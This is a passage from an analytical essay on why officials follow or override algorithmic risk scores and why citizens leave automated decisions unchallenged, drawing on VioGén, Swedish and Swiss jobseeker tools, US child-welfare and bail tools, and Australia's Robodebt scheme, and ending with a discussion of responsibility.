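Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer interviews the woman, looks at other evidence and answers 35 yes-or-no questions. The software weights the answers and assigns one of five risk levels: negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. Women at the higher levels get police patrols, while those at the lower levels mostly get follow-up calls.

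Reports about VioGén often state that police accept its scores about 95% of the time. The figure comes from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, which Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) cites. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, had no access to the system's data and did not count the overrides itself. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) attributes the figure to the audit but notes that the audit relied on limited data. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, attributes a rate of about 95% to Spanish officials. The officials may have made a new count or repeated the old one, and the ministry has revised VioGén over the years.

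Eticas also reports the figure in two ways, as the share of scores that officers leave unchanged and as the share of officers who leave scores unchanged. These would be different findings. If officers leave 95% of scores unchanged, every officer might override one score in 20, or a few might make nearly all the changes.

Officers can apparently raise the tool's score but not lower it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* says they can increase a score by hand, and a press article in the AI Incident Database says they may only increase it. If so, an officer who considers a level too high can't lower it, and nobody can raise a level that is already extreme. The 95% would then include cases in which the officer had no choice.

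It may also miss some of her influence. She decides how to answer the questions, so she can sometimes get the level she thinks is right without recording an override, much as the Polish clerks could steer an interview towards a profile.

Nobody has published evidence on whether the other 5% of decisions protected women better. Such evidence would require comparing women whose risk level an officer raised with similar women whose risk level stayed the same. The Interior Ministry, which runs VioGén, has not released comprehensive data on its effectiveness and has refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm.

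The figures on killings do not supply the missing information. The New York Times found the risk levels of 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. VioGén had rated 55 of them (56%) as negligible or low risk. About 83% of the women in active cases have those ratings, so killings seem to be less common among them than among women with higher scores. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different periods and women with higher scores receive more protection. The ministry also says that in some cases the killing happened more than a year after the first assessment or a different partner committed it.

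A later attack also doesn't prove that a low score was wrong. According to the ministry, about 14% of the women whom VioGén rated as low risk have reported further harm. If "low" means a risk of roughly one in seven, some of these women will suffer another attack even when the tool has estimated their risk correctly. An officer needs a sign that a particular woman's risk is higher than her answers suggest.

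An officer may have little reason to question a risk score if she has not gathered the evidence that could contradict it. In January 2022, Lobna Hemid reported her husband for beating her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. Spain's VioGén system rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. The police report noted that Hemid was tired and wanted to end the interview. Her neighbours told the New York Times that the police had not interviewed them. The police also had not interviewed staff at her children's school, who said they had seen signs of trouble.

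Several explanations fit her decision, and the 95% figure is compatible with all of them. If she had no time to interview the neighbours, her working conditions helped induce her acceptance. If she didn't realise how wrong the score could be when answers were incomplete, she accepted it through ignorance. She may also have stopped looking because she already had a score, or trusted the tool because it usually gave sensible results.

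### Programmes for jobseekers in Sweden

Sweden's public employment service has much better records. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers about people who became unemployed in 2022. An algorithm used 26 pieces of information to estimate how likely each person was to find work within six months. It then recommended that the person either search independently or join a programme, such as coaching or vocational training. Caseworkers saw the recommendation but not the score behind it.

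Jobseekers chose a time for a remote meeting without knowing whom they would meet, and the agency assigned caseworkers more or less at random. Caseworkers who often overrode the tool and those who rarely did therefore met similar jobseekers, so Rambjer could compare the caseworkers' results.

| Recommendation | Decisions | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Search independently | 118,618 | 9.3% |
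| Join a programme | 12,087 | 53.7% |

Caseworkers followed about 86.5% of all recommendations but overrode more than half of the recommendations for a programme. The overall rate is high mainly because the tool recommended independent search for nine in ten people, and caseworkers usually agreed.

Some of these overrides may be artefacts of the records. The agency did not store the final decision, so Rambjer inferred it, mostly from whether the person started a programme within three months. A case could therefore count as an override if the person should have received intensive support but their course began late.

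On average, the overrides did not improve decisions. Rambjer first looked at people whom caseworkers left to look for work on their own. These people should find work quickly if caseworkers are good at reserving programmes for those who need them most. Their employment rate after six months was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to go without a programme. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm by this measure.

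Compared with strict adherence to the tool, the average rate of overrides also reduced total full-time employment after six months by an estimated 1.4 percentage points. After 12 months the estimated reduction was about half as large and could have been due to chance. Training may take longer than a year to raise employment, so the study could understate the benefits of sending more people to programmes.

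The result is striking because the tool classified only 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. The agency updated it in April 2023 because of this poor performance. Caseworkers had many errors to catch, but the errors were hard to find because a person just above the cut-off for independent search looked the same on the screen as someone far above it.

Some overrides were well founded. Caseworkers had to record a reason when they rejected a recommendation for job search assistance, which is coaching by a private company. The most common reason was that the person already had some work or would soon start a job. About 79% of these people were in full-time work within six months, compared with an expected 56% for jobseekers in general. When caseworkers rejected the recommendation because the person had declined the help, only about 24% found full-time work.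 These overrides probably left people without help they needed, but they were not necessarily mistakes, because the agency's rules told caseworkers to consider such preferences.

The overrides also changed who received support. The algorithm recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of people born in Sweden, a larger gap than Rambjer's estimates of their job prospects justified. Caseworkers narrowed the gap, assigning 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of Swedish-born people to programmes. However, Swedish-born jobseekers whose caseworkers made more overrides had lower employment within a year, while immigrants showed no clear difference.

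The Swedish tool predicts who will find work but does not estimate whom a programme would help. Rambjer suggests that caseworkers may have been trying to correct for this but could not tell who would benefit. Their decisions look more like an attempt, with limited success, to choose people the programme would help than like deference to the tool.

### Predictions without recommendations in Fribourg

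A tool can change officials' behaviour even when it doesn't recommend an action. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) studies an algorithm, tested in the Swiss canton of Fribourg, that predicted how long each newly registered jobseeker would be unemployed but did not recommend what to do. The canton wanted caseworkers to identify people at risk of long unemployment and support them early.

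The experiment covered 3,183 jobseekers and 86 caseworkers, mostly in the winter of 2013–14. Caseworkers first recorded their own estimate of how long each person would take to find a job. The software then showed them the algorithm's prediction for a randomly chosen half of their cases.

Caseworkers acted on the predictions, but in the opposite way to what the canton intended. When the algorithm predicted a short period of unemployment, they became more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month. These jobseekers left unemployment sooner, and their later wages did not change. The effect was largest when the caseworker had also expected the person to find work quickly. The extra attention therefore helped people who already had good prospects and did not reach those the canton had wanted to help.

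Arni and Körtner attribute this to fear of blame. Supervisors monitored how quickly jobseekers found work and discussed the results with caseworkers. Without a prediction, a caseworker could attribute a long period of unemployment to a difficult case. But if the algorithm had predicted 90 days and the jobseeker was still unemployed after 150, the caseworker looked careless. She could protect herself by working harder on the cases predicted to be easy.

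The experiment shows convincingly that the predictions changed behaviour, because caseworkers saw a random selection of them. The reason for the change is less certain, because nobody varied what supervisors could see or how they judged results. Arni and Körtner rule out one alternative, that caseworkers prefer easy cases, because when caseworkers did not see a prediction, they made no extra effort for people they expected to find work quickly.

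If fear of blame is the right explanation, this is close to induced acceptance. Caseworkers treated a prediction as a target because of how their employer judged results, and this led them away from the policy's goal. Knowing more about the algorithm would not have removed the pressure. A follow rate could not have revealed the problem, because there was no recommendation to accept or reject.

### Child welfare in Allegheny and Douglas counties

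A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created an unusually good test of whether officials notice bad advice. Workers on the county's child-abuse hotline decide whether to investigate each report. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that the authorities will later remove a child from home or receive another report about the child.

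For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from incorrect information. The county discovered this only later. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, compares the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown.

After the county introduced the tool, workers' decisions moved closer to its assessments, but they followed it less often when the displayed score was wrong. They tended to investigate cases whose risk the tool had understated, and so avoided errors of omission. The workers could see the family's records and knew what the caller had said, which gave them grounds to doubt a score that did not match this information.

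These overrides improved decisions in the sense of bringing them closer to what a correctly working tool would have recommended. A "wrong" score here means one that the software calculated from bad data. The comparison does not show whether workers noticed when the tool worked as designed but still misjudged the danger to a child. Many of the wrong scores were only slightly off, so following one often did little harm.

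If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, a worker needed her supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. Workers showed a slight automation bias when this rule applied, in that they were somewhat more likely to go along with a mistaken score. The need for approval could have induced them to accept it. But the rule applied only to very high scores, and a worker might have deferred to such a score even if she could have rejected it alone. The data do not separate these effects.

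Disparities in how the county treated racial and income groups would also have been substantially larger if workers had followed the tool in every case. Introducing the tool did not change the existing disparities, so overrides mainly prevented it from making them worse.

The hotline workers had received minimal information about how the tool worked, according to research by Kawakami and colleagues cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023). They considered it unreliable and made a collaborative game of guessing its scores to learn more about it. Not knowing how a tool works can therefore make officials sceptical instead of compliant.

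Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, relied on their risk score even less. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of the caseworkers' discussions in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they rarely changed their decision to match it, and usually explained the difference by saying that the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history or lacked context.

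Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to algorithms among the caseworkers, who were willing to discuss the score and seem to have treated it as one more piece of evidence. The transcripts show how caseworkers justified their decisions to each other, but not whether children were safer as a result. The caseworkers' explanation could be correct, since a risk score based on old records may well miss a recent change in a family, but it could also be a convenient way to dismiss any score they disliked.

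### Judges and risk scores

Judges in the United States often override risk assessments. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research and conclude that these tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Their best evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) presented as the first of its kind.

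*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date or commit another offence. At the first hearing, a judge chose between releasing the person without a deposit and requiring cash bail. In randomly selected cases, the judge received the risk scores and a recommendation.

The trial covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received a recommendation followed it 70% of the time, but that figure overstates the tool's influence because they would have made many of the same choices without it. They made about as many errors as judges who decided without a recommendation, both for men and women and across racial groups.

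If judges had followed every recommendation, they would have made more errors than they did without the tool, mainly because it recommended cash bail too often. By overriding it, judges spared some people an unnecessary payment. The overrides improved on the tool's recommendations, but judges' decisions were no better with the tool than without it.

Rambjer cites work by Angelova and colleagues, who found that judges' overrides reduced predictive accuracy on average. Some of the 62 judges in that research nevertheless did better than the algorithm. The judges who did better and those who did worse both used information that the algorithm lacked. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges were more cautious about releasing people with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The others were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which was a weak predictor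 of whether they would commit an offence or miss court.

Comparisons like these are difficult because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues, like Rambjer, addressed this by using cases that were assigned to officials by chance. When a lenient judge releases people whom a strict judge would detain, the later behaviour of those released helps to estimate how the strict judge's detainees would have behaved.

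Overrides can also be unfair. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia judges who departed from a sentencing tool's advice were more lenient towards some groups but gave longer sentences to black defendants. Fogliato and colleagues cite a similar finding by Albright that judges making pretrial decisions overrode low and moderate risk scores more often when the defendant was black. An agency that encouraged more overrides without checking who benefits could increase such differences.

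Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that the available evidence does not suggest overreliance. That is a reasonable reading of research on American judges, who are used to deciding independently and hear from lawyers on both sides. The conclusion is hard to apply to police officers or benefits clerks.

### Why officials defer in some places and not in others

The clearest difference between these settings is how much the official knows that the tool does not. A hotline worker has heard what the caller said, a Swedish caseworker may learn that someone starts a job next month, and a judge hears arguments in court. A Spanish officer, by contrast, enters much of what she knows into VioGén through her answers, so unless she investigates further, she has little other information that could contradict the result. We would therefore expect even a careful officer to have a high follow rate. Extra knowledge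 makes overrides more likely but does not guarantee that they are right, as the Swedish caseworkers and the less successful judges show.

A heavier workload probably makes officials less likely to override recommendations, but the field evidence is thin. Eticas cites a suggestion by Estévez Mendoza that Spanish officers question VioGén less when they are busier. Their workload is heavy, with about 20 new cases a day in the province of Seville and, in some places, a single officer responsible for more than 100 women. But Saxena and Guha describe child welfare agencies in the United States as short of money and staff too, and workers in Allegheny County still overrode bad scores. None of these studies varied officials' caseloads, so they cannot show how much a heavier workload would increase deference.

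Experience does not have a consistent effect either. In Sweden, caseworkers who did better than the algorithm had no more experience than those who did worse, though those who did better made fewer overrides. Police in Spain were sceptical of VioGén at first but came to use it routinely, whereas judges in Virginia paid less attention to their tool's recommendations over time. An official who repeatedly sees a tool make the same mistake has reason to discount it, but a Spanish officer may not learn what happened to the women she assessed.

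Agencies also introduced the tools in different ways. Spain tied each VioGén level to a set of protective measures and apparently allowed officers to change the level only upwards. An officer who raises a level therefore commits colleagues to patrols they may not have the staff to carry out. Allegheny County presented its score as help when a call left the risk unclear, and required a supervisor's approval only at the top of the scale. In a randomised pilot by Behncke and colleagues (2006), caseworkers largely disregarded a tool for choosing employment programmes. Rambjer reports that the pilot found no significant effect on employment.

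Caseworkers at the Swedish agency often rejected job search assistance, even though the agency strongly advised against doing so and made them record a reason when they did. A reason such as "starts work in March" takes seconds to write and is easy to defend. The same requirement may deter an official far more when she has only a vague suspicion.

Fear of blame can also make officials either more or less likely to follow a recommendation. Arni and Körtner also cite Albright's finding that judges follow a recommendation partly because it protects them if the defendant reoffends. In Fribourg, by contrast, a prediction left a caseworker without an excuse. Whether a tool protects an official from blame or exposes her to it depends on whether her superiors judge her by the advice she followed or by the result.

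None of these studies establishes how much acceptance comes from inducement, ignorance or justified trust. Researchers could separate them by changing one condition at a time. If officers given more time per case raised more VioGén levels, and raised the right ones, lack of time was part of the cause. If they did so after learning which kinds of case the tool misjudges, ignorance was part of the cause. If neither change made a difference and the scores were accurate, the officers probably had good reason to accept them. Researchers might be able to make a first attempt with the Interior Ministry's existing records, for example by comparing similar cases from busy and quiet days at the same police station.

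## Why citizens leave decisions unchallenged

Accepting an algorithmic decision can mean approving of a public body's use of the software or just not contesting the result. Someone who thinks a benefits algorithm is unjust may still pay the debt it calculates because an appeal would cost more than the debt. Others may be happy for software to process their tax returns but appeal when it gets their tax wrong. An agency that receives few appeals therefore cannot conclude that people approve of its system.

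Citizens may accept a decision through ignorance, because they do not understand how the agency reached it, or their acceptance may be induced, because contesting the decision would be too burdensome.

### What people do not know

Someone who does not know that software produced a decision has no reason to ask whether it used the wrong data. In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which oversees freedom of information, reported on 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. According to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*, only four disclosed that they used automation. Nine others mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. Some of these agencies may not have automated anything, but the reviewers found outside evidence that two had. In the UK, Privacy International complains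 that migrants subject to IPIC are not told about it.

A notice that mentions software may still not help the recipient challenge a decision. If a letter says only that an automated system calculated a debt, the recipient can't tell which figure is wrong. To find the mistake, he needs to see the figures the system used and how it calculated the debt from them.

### What an appeal costs

A customer who dislikes one bank's credit algorithm can try another bank, but people who need unemployment benefit usually have nowhere else to go, because public bodies are the sole providers of some services (Schmager, Grøder and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring citizens’ stances on AI in public services*). A claimant may also need the money this week, while an appeal would take months. The agency did not create this need, but it sets the deadline and decides what counts as proof, and these burdens make the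 claimant's acceptance induced.

A citizen may also fear, sometimes with good reason, that a complaint will make matters worse. In November 2025 Australia's aged care system began requiring the use of a tool that sets a person's level of funding from data that human assessors collect. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that many people who asked for a reassessment after their health deteriorated received a lower level of support, and that assessors could not override the tool. The health department received 834 requests for internal review of the tool's decisions. That number excludes anyone who heard about such cases and decided not to ask for a reassessment.

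### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme popularly known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover benefit overpayments. The scheme had little or no human oversight, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. In most cases, therefore, no official reviewed the software's output, as one would in decision support, and the people who received the demands were the main check on it.

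The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the calculation. The software took a person's annual employment income from tax records and divided it by 26, the number of fortnights in a year. It compared this average with the income they had reported for each fortnight on benefit. If the average was higher, the department inferred that they had under-reported their earnings and invited them to prove otherwise. If they did not, it demanded repayment.

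Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits do not. An expert who wrote a report for the public inquiry into the scheme explained in The Conversation that the method was particularly unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, or A$26,000 in total. He then stops work to study and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other 13. Under a simplified income test, he can earn A$150 a fortnight before losing any benefit, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. He correctly reports that he earns nothing while studying.

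| While he is studying | Using his actual income | Using averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$75 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$425 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,525 |

The tax record is accurate and the student has reported honestly, but the software has counted half of his wages as income from months when he had no job. The more he earned before claiming, the more he appears to owe. If he had earned A$2,300 a fortnight, the department would have demanded his entire benefit back.

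### Why people paid

To disprove the debt, the student has to show that he had no earnings in certain fortnights. These could be several years in the past, because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, people often had to find old payslips and bank statements, although the department had the legal power to obtain them itself. The department also gave people few ways to ask why it had raised a debt.

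A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why an honest person might pay anyway. Suppose the documents would cost the student A$600 in fees and lost wages. He does not know how the department arrived at its figure, assumes it has evidence against him and gives himself a 10% chance of winning. He would then gain A$552.50 on average by contesting the debt, less than the A$600 it would cost him.

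If he knew that the department had merely divided his annual income by 26, he might put his chance at 80%. Contesting the debt would then be worth A$4,420, so he would do it. He would also contest it if the department obtained the documents for him, because even a 10% chance is worth taking when it costs almost nothing. For a debt of A$500, however, better information alone would not be enough, because an 80% chance of avoiding it is worth only A$400, which is less than the cost of contesting it.

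The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, which is about A$2,000 each. TRT World puts the amount recovered at A$1.76 billion, but this is hard to reconcile with its report that the government agreed to repay just over A$720 million. The larger figure may include unpaid debts.

Recipients told the inquiry they were afraid when notices arrived and debt collectors contacted them. The totals do not separate people who believed the notice from people who knew it was wrong but could not prove it or were too frightened to try, so payment is weak evidence of approval.

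### What the Royal Commission found

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, published its report in July 2023 and made 57 recommendations. It found that averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with social security law. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. TRT World reports that the inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides.

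The inquiry also examined why nobody had stopped the scheme earlier. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 did not disclose the averaging or mention advice from the Department of Social Services that using averages in this way was unlawful. In the preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, Commissioner Catherine Holmes finds it remarkable how little interest there seems to have been in making sure the scheme was legal.

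The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme after public criticism and concluded in April 2017 that it was operating lawfully. A recipient who suspected that averaging was unlawful would then have found that an independent watchdog disagreed. The scheme continued for more than two years, until the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging broke the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation.

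Successful appeals help other people only if those people hear about them. The Royal Commission recommended publishing important first-instance tribunal decisions on social security and alerting senior officials to cases that raise significant legal issues. With such a system, the student could have learned whether a tribunal had already rejected the calculation behind his debt.

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported on six people the inquiry had referred to it. It found corrupt conduct by two of them, the official who misled the Ombudsman and a manager who misled colleagues preparing the 2015 proposal. It cleared the other four. It referred no one for prosecution because the admissible evidence was too weak for a criminal case.

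### Compensation and reform

The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action by agreeing to refund the money it had recovered, cancel outstanding demands and pay A$112 million in compensation. The claimants challenged this settlement after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence.

In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). This averages A$3,800 each. In August the company that funded the class action appealed over its own payout, Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the government also planned a law to exempt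 the compensation from tax and benefit income tests, and that payment was expected before the end of 2026.

Reform of automated decisions has been slower. The Royal Commission wanted agencies to explain in plain language how they automate decisions, give people a clear path to review and make their business rules available to independent experts. It also recommended restoring a six-year limit on debt recovery and suspending recovery during a dispute unless the law expressly allowed it to continue. Two and a half years later, the Information Commissioner found only four agencies that disclosed their use of automation. In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing a legal framework, iTnews reported.

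A bill to reform Australia's disability insurance scheme would let computers make decisions that involve discretion or judgement, iTnews reported. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warned that people would find it harder to get such a decision reviewed. The bill passed a parliamentary vote in August 2026 (Weisenberger, *Robodebt encore?*, 2026). On 7 September an independent member of parliament introduced a separate bill that would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements and require them to explain automated decisions. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) listed it that day as still before parliament.

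### What people say they approve of

Researchers usually study approval by describing a system to people who have not received a decision from it. In 2022, Schmager and colleagues showed 20 people in Norway a prototype of a welfare service that used AI and interviewed them about it. The participants generally reacted positively, which the researchers attribute to high trust in the Norwegian government, a reasonable balance between individual and collective benefits, and human involvement and transparency that reassured people.

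These interviews help explain why people might welcome such a service, but 20 participants are too few to show how common the view is. The results may also not apply well to other countries, because trust in government is high in Norway. None of the participants stood to lose money or had to decide whether to appeal.

Wuttke and colleagues analysed answers from a larger group of 1,198 people in the UK. Each participant read about three public tasks: administering taxes, approving welfare benefits and assessing risk for bail decisions. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned a description of human staff, AI with practical benefits, or AI with the same benefits and a warning. The warning was that the government would become dependent on AI, that people could not fully contest its decisions, or that its workings were opaque.

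Participants' average trust in government was 3.71 when they read only about the benefits of AI, compared with 3.21 when they read the description of human staff. Their sense of losing control was also higher, by 0.36 points. People can therefore think better of a government that uses AI while feeling that they have less influence over it.

Each warning reduced trust below the level for human staff, even though participants had also read about the benefits. On a scale from 1 to 7, the sense of losing control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4. Depending on the warning, between 65.6% and 70.5% of participants wanted the state to use less AI.

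Approval that disappears when people hear about a system's problems looks much like acceptance through ignorance. But the experiment does not show that informed citizens would reject AI in general. No participants read a similar warning about human officials, whose decisions can also be opaque and hard to contest, and such a warning might have reduced trust just as much.

Wuttke and colleagues also ran a preliminary test with 301 people. Those who read that AI decisions were hard to contest agreed less that they could effectively challenge unfair treatment by the state. People who doubt that they can do so may not bother to appeal, but the researchers measured only beliefs and gave participants nothing to appeal against.

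### Whether "a human decides" is reassuring

People seem to want an official involved in decisions about them. Schmager and colleagues cite research by Aoki, which found that those affected were not ready to leave such decisions entirely to AI. Participants in Schmager and colleagues' own study were reassured that humans were involved. They could not see how carefully an official would review a case, so their approval must have depended on what they assumed the official would do.

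Telling people that "a human decides" would therefore probably raise their approval even if the official accepted every recommendation without reading the file. Neither the Norwegian interviews nor the British survey examined this. Researchers could test it by telling two groups that an official makes the final decision, and telling only one of them that she has two minutes for each case and rarely departs from the software's advice. If that group approved less, it would show that the assurance alone leads people to approve more than they would if they knew how limited the review was.

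A true statement about human oversight can also mislead people. The Australian Information Commissioner's review describes an agency that says it does not use AI without human oversight, although its online portal calculates fees automatically. The statement may be accurate if the fee calculator is too simple to count as AI. But someone charged the wrong fee could read the statement and conclude that a person had checked the amount.

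An explanation can also reassure someone without helping him find a mistake. The Norwegian participants liked having information about the data and the model's logic, and the British participants felt less in control when they read that AI was opaque, but both results concern only how people feel about a system. The department could truthfully have told the student that it had compared his reported income with tax records. That would have sounded careful, but he needed to know that it had divided his annual income by 26.

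### Consent without a way to opt out

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that AI can appear to give people a meaningful choice while weakening their ability to make one. Ji takes the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for facing a life-changing and often irreversible choice and making it one's own. She contrasted this with drifting, in which a person ends up in a new life through inertia or circumstance. According to Ji, someone who follows a system's recommendation or fails to appeal may seem to have chosen the result, even though the system had already shaped which options seemed realistic or responsible.

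Ji is concerned with how people form their aims in life and does not argue for a legal right to opt out of automation, but the argument can be extended to public services. A claimant who signs an agreement to automated processing because he cannot otherwise apply for a benefit has had little choice. The right to appeal comes too late to change this because, as Ji points out, such remedies usually begin after someone else has decided what counts as eligibility or need. The harm is greatest for people with little money or support, who are least able to recover from a wrong path. Ji therefore wants institutions to record the assumptions behind recommendations, let people revisit decisions and offer second chances.

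A defender of automation can reply that the state should not need each person's consent. People don't choose whether to have a tax audit, and a fraud check that they could decline would miss those with the most to hide. In the social contract theory that Schmager and colleagues use, citizens collectively accept the state's authority in return for benefits that only the state can provide. Parliament then decides by law what agencies may do, and appeals correct mistakes in individual cases.

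This reply allows some individual choice. Schmager and colleagues note that European public bodies may need people's consent before reusing their personal data to train AI. A claimant could refuse that reuse and still have his own claim checked.

The reply is persuasive where the law authorises the system and people can realistically appeal. Robodebt met neither condition. Its averaging was unlawful, and ministers had approved a proposal that did not mention averaging, so even the collective decision was made partly in ignorance. An appeal required evidence that many recipients could not easily obtain.

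An agency that relies on appeals to justify a system could measure whether people appeal when they should. Suppose it audits a random sample of debts and finds 100 that are false, but only five of the 100 people affected had appealed. It would then have good reason to ask the other 95 why they left a wrong decision unchallenged.

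## Who is responsible for an unexamined decision

When someone does challenge a wrong decision, the official who signed it may not know enough to explain it. The personnel officer with the CV software was in this position, and the rejected applicant may have no right to question the officer's manager or the supplier instead. Loi and Spielkamp argue that if a supplier's goals have shaped the decision, the public body is answerable "only formally, but not substantially".

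Blaming the officer would not give the applicant an explanation, and the officer's replacement would have the same tool, training and deadlines. Loi and Spielkamp do not conclude that the officer is innocent, because relying on the tool was still her own action. Her share of the responsibility depends on why she relied on it.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, explain them with the example of a person who oversees a delivery drone. She is responsible for a crash only if she caused or contributed to it, and only if she understood why the drone was crashing and how to prevent it. Many philosophers make the causal condition stricter and require control, meaning that she could have acted otherwise.

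Induced acceptance mainly weakens an official's control, and acceptance through ignorance weakens her knowledge. This distinction is an interpretation that Loi and Spielkamp do not make. They treat both failures as a lack of meaningful control. The distinction is imperfect, because an official under pressure can still refuse to sign if she accepts the consequences. But it helps settle when each failure excuses her, because people were judging excuses of pressure and ignorance long before decision software existed.

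### When the excuses fail

Pressure is a weak excuse when the consequences of resisting it would have been minor compared with the harm at stake. An official who wrongly refuses a family's rent support has a better excuse if she would otherwise have lost her job than if she would have received a mild reprimand. She may also have been able to resist outside the individual case. If she could safely have told her manager that the target left no time for checks, but said nothing for a year, she shares responsibility for the refusals that followed. If she did tell him and he ignored her, he bears more of the responsibility.

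Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments show that people can resist strong pressure. Participants believed that they were giving another person electric shocks on an experimenter's orders. According to Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, 70% refused when they could see the victim and 35% when they could not. Participants did not risk their jobs by refusing, so an official may find it harder to refuse. *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* cites earlier research in which people who followed orders to harm others tended to feel less responsible. An official may feel this too, but the feeling does not show that she was unable to refuse, so it does not settle whether she has an excuse.

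Ignorance excuses an official only if it was not her fault. It was her fault if she skipped training on the tool's limits, or if she kept accepting a type of recommendation after several people had won appeals against it. The Dutch officials who checked childcare applications had a much better excuse for not knowing how the model had selected a file, because the tax authority hid both the score and the reasons from them.

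Managers can have a motive to stay ignorant. Loi and Spielkamp note that after a disaster involving a large organisation, courts often struggle to convict anyone of the most serious charges. One reason is that the people in charge count as responsible for a harmful design only if information about its effects reached them. A manager could therefore protect himself by never asking for error rates. To prevent this, one has to judge him by what his job required him to find out.

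Some people can cite both induced acceptance and ignorance as excuses. Cummings describes how the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three people. The operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they lacked training. Neither better training nor more time alone would have fixed both the time pressure and their ignorance of which displays to distrust.

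*Computer Says No*, by Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), applies a similar principle to offices: "Responsibility can never exceed the scope for decision-making." If software discriminates and the employer has not enabled staff to understand and question it, the employer cannot hold them accountable for the discrimination. The principle is sound, but an official who is allowed to override a recommendation still has some scope to decide. She may bear some responsibility for the case in front of her even if she bears none for the tool's design.

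### One wrongful refusal of benefit

Suppose a self-employed taxi driver is entitled to housing benefit. The agency's tool, which developers built from the records of salaried employees, treats his uneven income as a sign of undeclared earnings and recommends refusing his claim. The caseworker accepts the recommendation, and the driver falls behind on his rent.

In one version of the story, she knows that the tool misjudges self-employed people. She has asked for more time to check their files, but her manager has kept a target that makes this impossible. The supplier has told the agency about the problem and offered to correct it at a fair price. The minister has promised parliament faster decisions and knows that the target leaves no time for checks.

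In the other version, the caseworker has plenty of time but has never heard of the problem. The supplier mentioned it once, deep in a technical manual. The manager received the manual but did not read it. The minister approved the tool based on a briefing that left out the problem.

| | Induced acceptance | Acceptance through ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Partly responsible, because she knew the refusal was probably wrong. Her share shrinks if refusing to sign would have cost her job. | Hardly responsible, unless she missed training or ignored a warning. |
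| Manager | Heavily responsible, because he knew about the problem and kept the target. | Heavily responsible, because his job included finding out the tool's limits and telling staff. |
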